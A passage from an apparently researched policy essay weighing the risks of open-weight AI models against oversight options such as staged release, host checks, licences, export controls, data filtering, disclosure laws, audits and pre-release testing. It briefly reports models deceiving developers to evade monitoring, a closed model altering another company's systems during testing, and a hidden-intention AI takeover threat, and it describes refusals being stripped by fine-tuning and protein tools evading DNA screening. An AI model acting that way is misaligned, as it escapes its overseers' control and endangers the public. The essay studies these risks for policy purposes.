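According to Zhang, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, then OpenAI's best closed model, on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting experiments. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models came within five points of the researchers' estimate for human experts. Wallace's team concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add at most a little to what open models could already do in biology. OpenAI judged even the retrained version to be below the danger level in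 its own policy and released the weights.

This was a better test than most developers carry out, because it examined the model an attacker could make instead of the one OpenAI was about to publish, which was trained to refuse harmful requests. But it measured only answers to questions, not laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Half could use the leading AI models of the time and half had only the internet, and all attempted harmless laboratory tasks of the kind virologists do. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with almost 7% of the others. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. So models that nearly matched experts on written questions gave novices little clear help with laboratory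 work.

The models in that trial are now more than a year old, and developers have become less confident since. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. Opus 4.6 is closed, so its operator can watch for such programmes. CAISI did not check whether GLM-5.2's answers to biology questions were right, and nobody has shown publicly whether open-weight models are now as useful for biological weapons as Opus 4.6 might be. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told Canadian legislators that present tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. This is a serious limitation for developers of open-weight models, who cannot take the weights back after release.

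### Checks on DNA orders

Investigators can look for signs of a biological weapons plot in DNA orders, whichever AI model the plotters used. Laboratories often buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and many of these companies compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which suppliers founded in 2009, requires its members to do both. A suspicious order looks the same to the supplier whether the customer planned it with Claude, an open model altered to stop refusing requests, or a textbook. The supplier's records therefore remain useful after someone publishes a model's weights, unlike an AI company's logs.

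Membership of the consortium is voluntary, so a customer turned away by one company can try another outside it. AI can also weaken these checks. In October 2025 researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that freely available AI tools for designing proteins could alter dangerous ones so that the screening software no longer recognised them. Before publishing, they told the suppliers and worked with them for months on better software, which caught about 97% of the altered versions most likely to be harmful. They also withheld some of their data. The letter's signatories hope openness will work this way, with outsiders using open tools to find weaknesses and helping to repair them before criminals can read about them. But the suppliers had a central system they could update, and there is no such system for published weights.

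Biologists doing legitimate work benefit from open weights because closed models refuse many of their questions. Alexander shows in Astral Codex Ten how quickly Claude Fable used to stop when a user mentioned biology. A health laboratory in a country that Anthropic does not serve may have no good model except an open one. Open weights help medicine, but they do not make it easier to monitor people planning an attack.

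### Fake sexual images in public and in private

A fake sexual image often comes to light because somebody shares it, and the victim or a friend finds it or a user reports it to the website. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed, counted 13 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2024 and about 3,440 in 2025. It placed almost two thirds of the 2025 videos in the most severe legal category. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) cites the increase as 26,385%. The percentage means little because the starting figure was so small, but more than 3,000 videos is a lot for something that hardly existed a year earlier. The true number is higher, since the charity can count only the videos it finds.

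Mai and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, ask how a regulator could tell which open-weight models people use to make fake sexual images. Hosting sites show download counts, any parent model named as the one a file was built from, and sample pictures that uploaders post. Many of the relevant files are add-ons called LoRAs, which adapt a general image model to a particular subject. Someone can make one on a home computer from a few photographs and share it separately from the model. A study that Mai and colleagues cite found that public sites hosted 35,000 add-ons or models that could produce sexual images of particular people without their consent.

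This is more revealing than most of what 10a Labs found for language models. A chatbot without refusals may have many uses, whereas an add-on trained on photographs of one woman to produce nude pictures of her has a clear purpose and an identifiable victim. Other researchers have traced the hosting companies and payment services behind "nudify" websites, which undress people in photographs and together receive more than 40 million visitors a month. The operators of these websites could monitor every request, but they make their money from the misuse. Police and regulators can put pressure on them through their payment companies without access to a model.

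Mai and colleagues warn that uploaders write much of this information themselves and can easily falsify it. It disappears when the files move to private forums or messaging groups.

Watermarks are more useful here than for text, at least in some investigations. A developer who builds a mark into an image model can look for it only in pictures that people post. But if police seize a computer that holds both a marked image and the model that produces that mark, they have evidence that the owner made the image, when he might otherwise claim to have downloaded it. This can matter in court because creating such an image may be a different offence from possessing it. Mai and colleagues found that studies disagree about whether marks survive when someone retrains the model.

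Police and websites also rely heavily on lists of digital fingerprints of known abuse pictures, which they compare with every upload. This works badly on new images, because a picture isn't on any list until somebody has reported it, and an offender can generate another in seconds. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires websites to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. This helps victims who know about a picture, but it doesn't protect them against new versions of it.

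Outsiders can't easily check whether an open model can produce child abuse material, because the obvious test is to try generating it, which is a crime. The United States has no exemption for researchers. In England and Wales, a 2026 law lets the government authorise approved organisations to run such tests, but according to Mai and colleagues the scheme is not yet operating. Researchers can therefore download the model's weights but may not legally run the most important test on them, while offenders can download the same weights and ignore the law.

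A closed model can do the same damage. At the turn of 2026, users of X asked Grok to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly as replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Outsiders could make this estimate only because the pictures were public. xAI could see all the requests from the beginning but restricted the feature only after an international outcry. It first limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers, and several days later announced that it would block all users from undressing real people. If people had been running an open-weight image model at home, nobody could have counted the images or blocked the requests.

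Wide access to image models does almost nothing to protect the people shown in fake sexual images, because having the model doesn't help them stop a fake. Companies can use published models to train detectors, which may help a woman prove that a picture of her is fake, but usually only after she has been humiliated. Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that the marginal risk of open models was considerable for these images, and there is no sign in the newer figures that it has fallen.

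### Can society wait for the first serious incident?

Because Alexander expects governments to react strongly after a first disaster, he advises people who worry about AI to save their political influence for dangers that would give no such warning. One such danger, he thinks, is a takeover by superintelligent AI, because the system would hide its intentions until it was ready. He thinks action against the misuse of open weights can wait, even if hacking costs billions of dollars before a ban.

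Alexander is mostly right about hacking. Attacks are common, most do limited damage, and many victims can restore their systems from backups. Published models also become less dangerous in one respect over time, because defenders fix the flaws those models can find. But people can't react to an open-weight model's role in an attack unless they know about it, and often they won't find out. An alarming incident also need not lead to stricter rules for open weights. A few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, the White House was planning to exempt American open models from its review. This doesn't refute Alexander, because closed models had carried out that attack.

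Fake sexual images are already a test of his theory, though he does not discuss them in these terms. Reddit users were swapping celebrities' faces into pornography by late 2017. The US passed its first federal law against distributing such images in 2025, the same year that England and Wales made it a crime to create them. The English law of 2026 also bans image generators made for the purpose. Society did react, but only after more than seven years, and general-purpose image models remained legal. Meanwhile, victims could not get back pictures that other people had copied. Waiting may be good politics in such a case, but it did not protect people who were targeted before the laws passed.

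Biology is the hardest case for Alexander. He points out that most bioterrorists are incompetent, and that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He reasons that AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. An attack that would have killed one person will kill two, and governments will panic. He admits that biological attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that no attack might happen between those two stages.

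The size of this risk depends on three quantities. Let *r* be the number of attempted attacks a year, *T* the number of years between slightly useful and extremely dangerous AI, and *q* the share of attempts in which investigators discover that AI helped. If attempts occur independently of each other, the chance of having no recognised warning is

*e*^(−*rqT*).

| Attempts | Years between | AI's role discovered | Chance of no warning |
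|---|---|---|---|
| One every five years | 2 | Always | 67% |
| Three every five years | 2 | Always | 30% |
| Three every five years | 2 | Half the time | 55% |
| 1,000 a year (hacking) | 2 | 1% of the time | Practically zero |

Alexander's argument depends on attacks becoming more frequent and on investigators recognising AI's role in them. He answers his own objection by suggesting that AI will make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. In the table, which uses invented numbers, a threefold increase in frequency cuts the chance of no warning from 67% to 30%, but much of that gain disappears if investigators recognise AI's role only half the time. They could ask the operator of a closed model for its logs, whereas with an open-weight model they would have to find the attacker's computer with its records intact. Waiting for a warning is therefore riskier with the open-weight models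 whose publication Alexander is willing to tolerate.

His other answer is that hacking alone will alarm governments enough to ban open weights before anyone uses them for a biological attack. That could happen, but a ban can stop only future releases, and people would already have copies of the models that caused the alarm. Programmers can fix the software that hackers use those models to attack, but people will still be about as vulnerable to viruses as they were when the developers published the weights.

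## Arrangements that combine wide access with oversight

A ban can't remove copies of a model that people already have, so developers and governments have to act mostly before publication, or at points they still control afterwards. They have begun to try several arrangements that combine wide access to AI with some oversight. Each lets someone monitor the model, its users, its effects or the organisation behind it, but none covers all four.

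### Two weeks with GLM-5.3

In a staged release, a developer lets a limited group use a model before publishing the weights. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2 in 2019, when it published four increasingly large versions between February and November and looked for signs of misuse between releases. Z.ai took two weeks with GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August 2026, gave selected security partners early access and published the weights on 28 August. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that only vetted partners could use the most sensitive attack-building features. It also quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly delayed weights for safety reasons.

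For those two weeks, GLM-5.3 was in effect a closed model, and Z.ai could monitor how its partners used it. In early September, the model's Hugging Face page listed 410,074 downloads in the past month, 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones, but did not show who had them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with that of OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register before using their strongest models for hacking.

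A delay also gives defenders time to fix flaws before criminals get the same tool, but two weeks was probably too short. According to eWeek, Z.ai's public register listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Only 53 had been disclosed at launch, according to The AI Wire's *Z.ai's GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai kept the other 2,383 under embargo, withholding the details so that attackers could not use them. Security researchers commonly give a program's makers 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it publicly. On that schedule, Z.ai would have withheld the weights until November. Instead, anyone who downloaded them in August could search the same projects for unfixed flaws.

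The release is a better example of gaining time than of choosing the right channel for a risky model, which is how Tse and colleagues, three of whom work for Z.ai, present it. Z.ai had spent the two weeks testing and strengthening its safeguards, but Anthropic's staff still removed the model's refusals on their first attempt.

### Checks by hosting companies

Tse and colleagues write that once a model's weights are public, the websites that distribute it and the companies that run it for others become responsible for identity checks and monitoring. How much of the model's use they can monitor depends on how many people need their services.

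GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights. *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, puts the minimum memory needed to run it at 217 GB, more than ten times what a typical laptop has. That is about 2.3 bits per weight, so the figure must refer to a heavily compressed copy. Z.ai has also published a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion weights. The table shows how much memory the weights alone take up.

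| Bits per weight | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,506 GB | 640 GB |
| 8 | 753 GB | 320 GB |
| 4 | 377 GB | 160 GB |
| 2.3 | 217 GB | 92 GB |

Most private individuals who want to use GLM-5.3 therefore need somebody else's computers. They can buy access from a host, which can read their requests, or rent a server and install the model themselves. The server company knows who pays and for how long, but it doesn't normally look at what customers run. An identity check would help investigators in both cases, though only a host could notice suspicious requests.

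Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the largest open-weight models is mainly a danger from people with money and expertise. A ransomware gang may have both. Misuse also requires less of each as developers publish smaller models with similar abilities, and crimes such as romance scams never required much of either, because a model on a home computer is good enough. Identity checks at hosts are most useful against a fairly narrow group, people who need a very large model and can't afford the hardware.

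### Licences and model cards

A developer can try to use its licence to set conditions on companies that host its model. Noze's *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* (2026) explains the one condition Z.ai added to an otherwise permissive licence. A company that sells access to the model must pass a security review by Z.ai if it and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion over any twelve months. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The clause exempts products with the model built in and services that only pass requests on to another host.

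This would apply to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which already have large security teams, but not to a small host that attracts customers by asking few questions. Z.ai may learn how a big host protects its service, but it may not learn anything about the host's customers.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 2026. All but two had a model card, a far higher share than researchers had found for the site as a whole. About three quarters had some specific safety information, but only 106 had an acceptable-use policy, which tells users what they may not do with the model. The most popular models had no better documentation than the others.

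Even a clear policy is hard to enforce. About 61% of the 500 models had permissive licences like those used for ordinary software, which leave little legal room for banning particular uses. These are copyright licences, and a court may decide that nobody holds copyright in a model's weights because no human wrote them. Chae and colleagues add that American courts have been sceptical of terms that users never actively accepted. The developer would also have to find the violator. *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that people had used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

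Developers can use model cards to publish what they tested and what went wrong, and a company with lawyers will probably comply with a model's licence. But neither model cards nor licences let anyone see how people use the model.

### Export controls

US export rules generally don't apply to information that is already public, so Khawam looks for points where somebody still has control. Access to a hosted model is one, as the June controls on Mythos and Fable showed. Khawam explains that Anthropic switched both off for everyone because it couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time. An operator that had checked its customers' nationality in advance might have been able to keep serving the Americans.

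Computer chips are another such point. In Anthropic's reply to the July letter, Amodei asked the government not to sell powerful chips to China and to act against smuggling. His main reason was military, but he thought a chip shortage would also leave fewer strong models beyond the reach of American law. Officials can use records of chip sales to see who is able to train or host a large model, but not to see how people use models that already exist.

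The controls have not prevented the releases that worry Amodei. The United States put Z.ai on its trade blacklist in January 2025, and the company has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. It might have published stronger models, or published sooner, if it had been able to buy American chips freely.

### Leaving out dangerous abilities

If a model can't help with a biological weapon, nobody needs to watch its users for people planning one. Some researchers therefore try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering the text it learns from.

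In the most encouraging experiment, from 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had removed material about biological threats. They then tried to restore the knowledge, as an attacker might, by training the models further on the missing kind of text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), and were no worse at unrelated tasks. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, write that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents.

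These were small models. OpenAI had less success with a larger one, gpt-oss, in which Casper and colleagues report that a form of filtering proved ineffective. They can't say exactly why, because developers rarely publish how much they filtered. From the studies so far, they conclude that filtering can work when it removes a whole field of science, but not when it removes a niche topic or tries to shape a model's attitudes. Tse and colleagues point out that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if somebody puts it in the prompt or lets the model search for it.

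Filtering training data is least promising as a safeguard against hacking. According to Z.ai, GLM-5.3 started from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from later training. Z.ai rewarded the model for finding flaws, and its ability to exploit them grew faster than the company expected. Removing hacking manuals from the base model's training text would not have prevented this. The company could have left out the security exercises, but that would have made the model less useful to defenders.

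Developers have also tried to make safeguards resist tampering, so that removing them would take about as much work as training a new model. Tse and colleagues' November 2026 review of this research is discouraging. Attackers can often undo the protections with a few steps of further training. "Unlearning", which is supposed to make a finished model forget something, mostly hides the knowledge. Researchers have broken leading versions by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Developers' tests can also make a safeguard look more durable than it is.

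A newer idea is to confine a dangerous ability to a separate part of the model during training and withhold that part at release. Amodei considers research on this by Anthropic and AE Studio promising, but Tse and colleagues note that such methods have worked only on a small scale. To speed up such work, Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the US government to promise to pay American developers tens of billions of dollars if they deliver open-weight models that meet set standards of safety and performance. That might produce better methods. For now, filtering can reduce the need for monitoring in some parts of biology, but no technique does the same for hacking.

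### Disclosure laws in California and the EU

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the EU's AI Act both require the largest developers to disclose safety risks. According to Chae and colleagues, the Californian law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the strictest European duties start at 10²⁵. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a model above these thresholds.

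| Arrangement | Status | What the authorities or invited outsiders see | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's law | Binding | Reports of serious incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | Each large developer's safety framework; a report on each new model; anonymised yearly summaries of incidents from 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Technical documents and reports of serious incidents | A summary of the training data |
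| EU code of practice | Voluntary way of complying with the Act | Safety frameworks and detailed reports on models | Summaries, where necessary |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | What auditors find | What the companies or the government choose to publish |
| Evaluators working inside Anthropic | Voluntary | Much of what an employee would see | What the evaluators and the company publish |

The California law covers more of what companies do than the others because it includes internal use, which customers and victims can't observe. It also protects employees who work on serious risks if they report a danger to the authorities. That could help expose misuse by a company's leaders, who control the official reports but can't be sure that every employee will stay silent.

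However, the law as California passed it in 2025 defines incidents narrowly. It treats loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured, and the break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody. Another category covers models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report.

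Incident reporting is harder still for open-weight models because the developer usually doesn't know about the incident. The EU makes anyone who substantially modifies a model responsible for the new version, including any duty to report incidents, but an anonymous uploader of uncensored models is unlikely to comply. Victims are more likely to report, and California accepts reports from the public, but a victim may not know that an AI was involved or which one. Tse and colleagues recommend that companies share warnings, so that a host or the operator of a closed model can alert the developer of an open-weight one.

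California's law may not last in its present form. The White House has proposed overriding state AI laws, though the proposal was not in force when AGORA collected its text in July (AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). Stanton reported on 30 November that federal legislation had largely stalled (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026), but this may change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January.

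### Auditors and the White House Accord

Auditors can examine records that a company would not publish. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and supervision by company boards.

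The companies' commitments had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that by the end of the year each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January. A company that misses the deadline faces no penalty, though the government has other means of pressure, as it showed with Anthropic in June. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that in September the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

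The value of these audits will depend on what the auditors are allowed to examine. An auditor who tests only the finished model would learn little that a customer couldn't. One with access to logs, internal messages and staff could find gaps like those METR found in OpenAI's monitoring. But the company hires the auditor and can replace it, so the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Accountants who audit public companies have the same conflict of interest, but governments deal with it through licensing, legal liability and inspections of the auditors, none of which a voluntary accord without penalties provides.

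Amodei (2026) goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing five principles for legislation that include placing evaluators inside companies with access similar to an employee's. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. An evaluator who is there every week has a better chance than a visiting auditor of hearing about a problem like the one an OpenAI team noticed in May. But she could also get used to the company's way of thinking, or avoid subjects that might lead the company to end her access.

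Academic researchers who study how models work internally need access to the weights. A company can give them that access on its own computers without publishing the weights. This would provide much of what researchers get from open weights, but the company could turn away anyone it considered unfriendly. Researchers would also learn little about misuse unless the company shared information from its logs.

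### Testing before release

Governments could require tests of both open and closed models before release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that Amodei wanted mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In his July reply he wrote that such tests would work only if they were global, which means China would have to take part. He thought this might be possible for biological weapons, since preventing them is in China's interest too. He also welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups.

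Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, would keep a model off the market only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. California uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk, and counts only harm from a single incident. Most of the scams and fake sexual images that people make with AI would fall far below these thresholds, so police, websites and operators would still have to deal with them after release.

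Critics object that testing an open-weight model is pointless because criminals will use a different version of it. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives the example of Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who asked a Chinese model without guardrails how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic and got an answer. The original model might have refused and so passed the test.

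MacCarthy replies that people can strip the safeguards from closed models too, for instance by fine-tuning them, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. He is right, but a regulator who tests only the original version would not know what the altered one can do, so it would be better to test both. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested a version it had retrained for dangerous biology. Tse and colleagues consider such tests necessary for the strongest open-weight models, and they would also set the limit for dangerous abilities lower than for closed models.

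Testers can't try every modification, however. Someone may later train the model on data that didn't exist during testing, or connect it to better tools. When a closed model changes like this, its operator can retest it and withdraw it if necessary. Approval of an open-weight model is permanent, so it has to cover versions that nobody has made yet. A lower limit allows for some of this uncertainty, but nobody knows how much lower it should be.

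MacCarthy wants governments to ban models that fail the test and to enforce the ban through Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. The journalist Tony Peng, whom he quotes, objects that weights spread around the world within minutes of publication and that a US ban would stop only legitimate users. MacCarthy compares this objection to the argument that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding. His proposal is most plausible for models the size of GLM-5.3, which few criminals can run without renting computers. It would do less to restrict smaller models or copies people already have, and cloud companies would have to look more closely at what their customers run.

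The current American review exempts open models. MacCarthy's example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered another company's systems during testing. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, which would exempt that version from the review. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. MacCarthy would require every model to pass the tests before entering the American market, which would give Chinese developers a commercial reason to cooperate. A developer that didn't need American customers could still publish its weights elsewhere.
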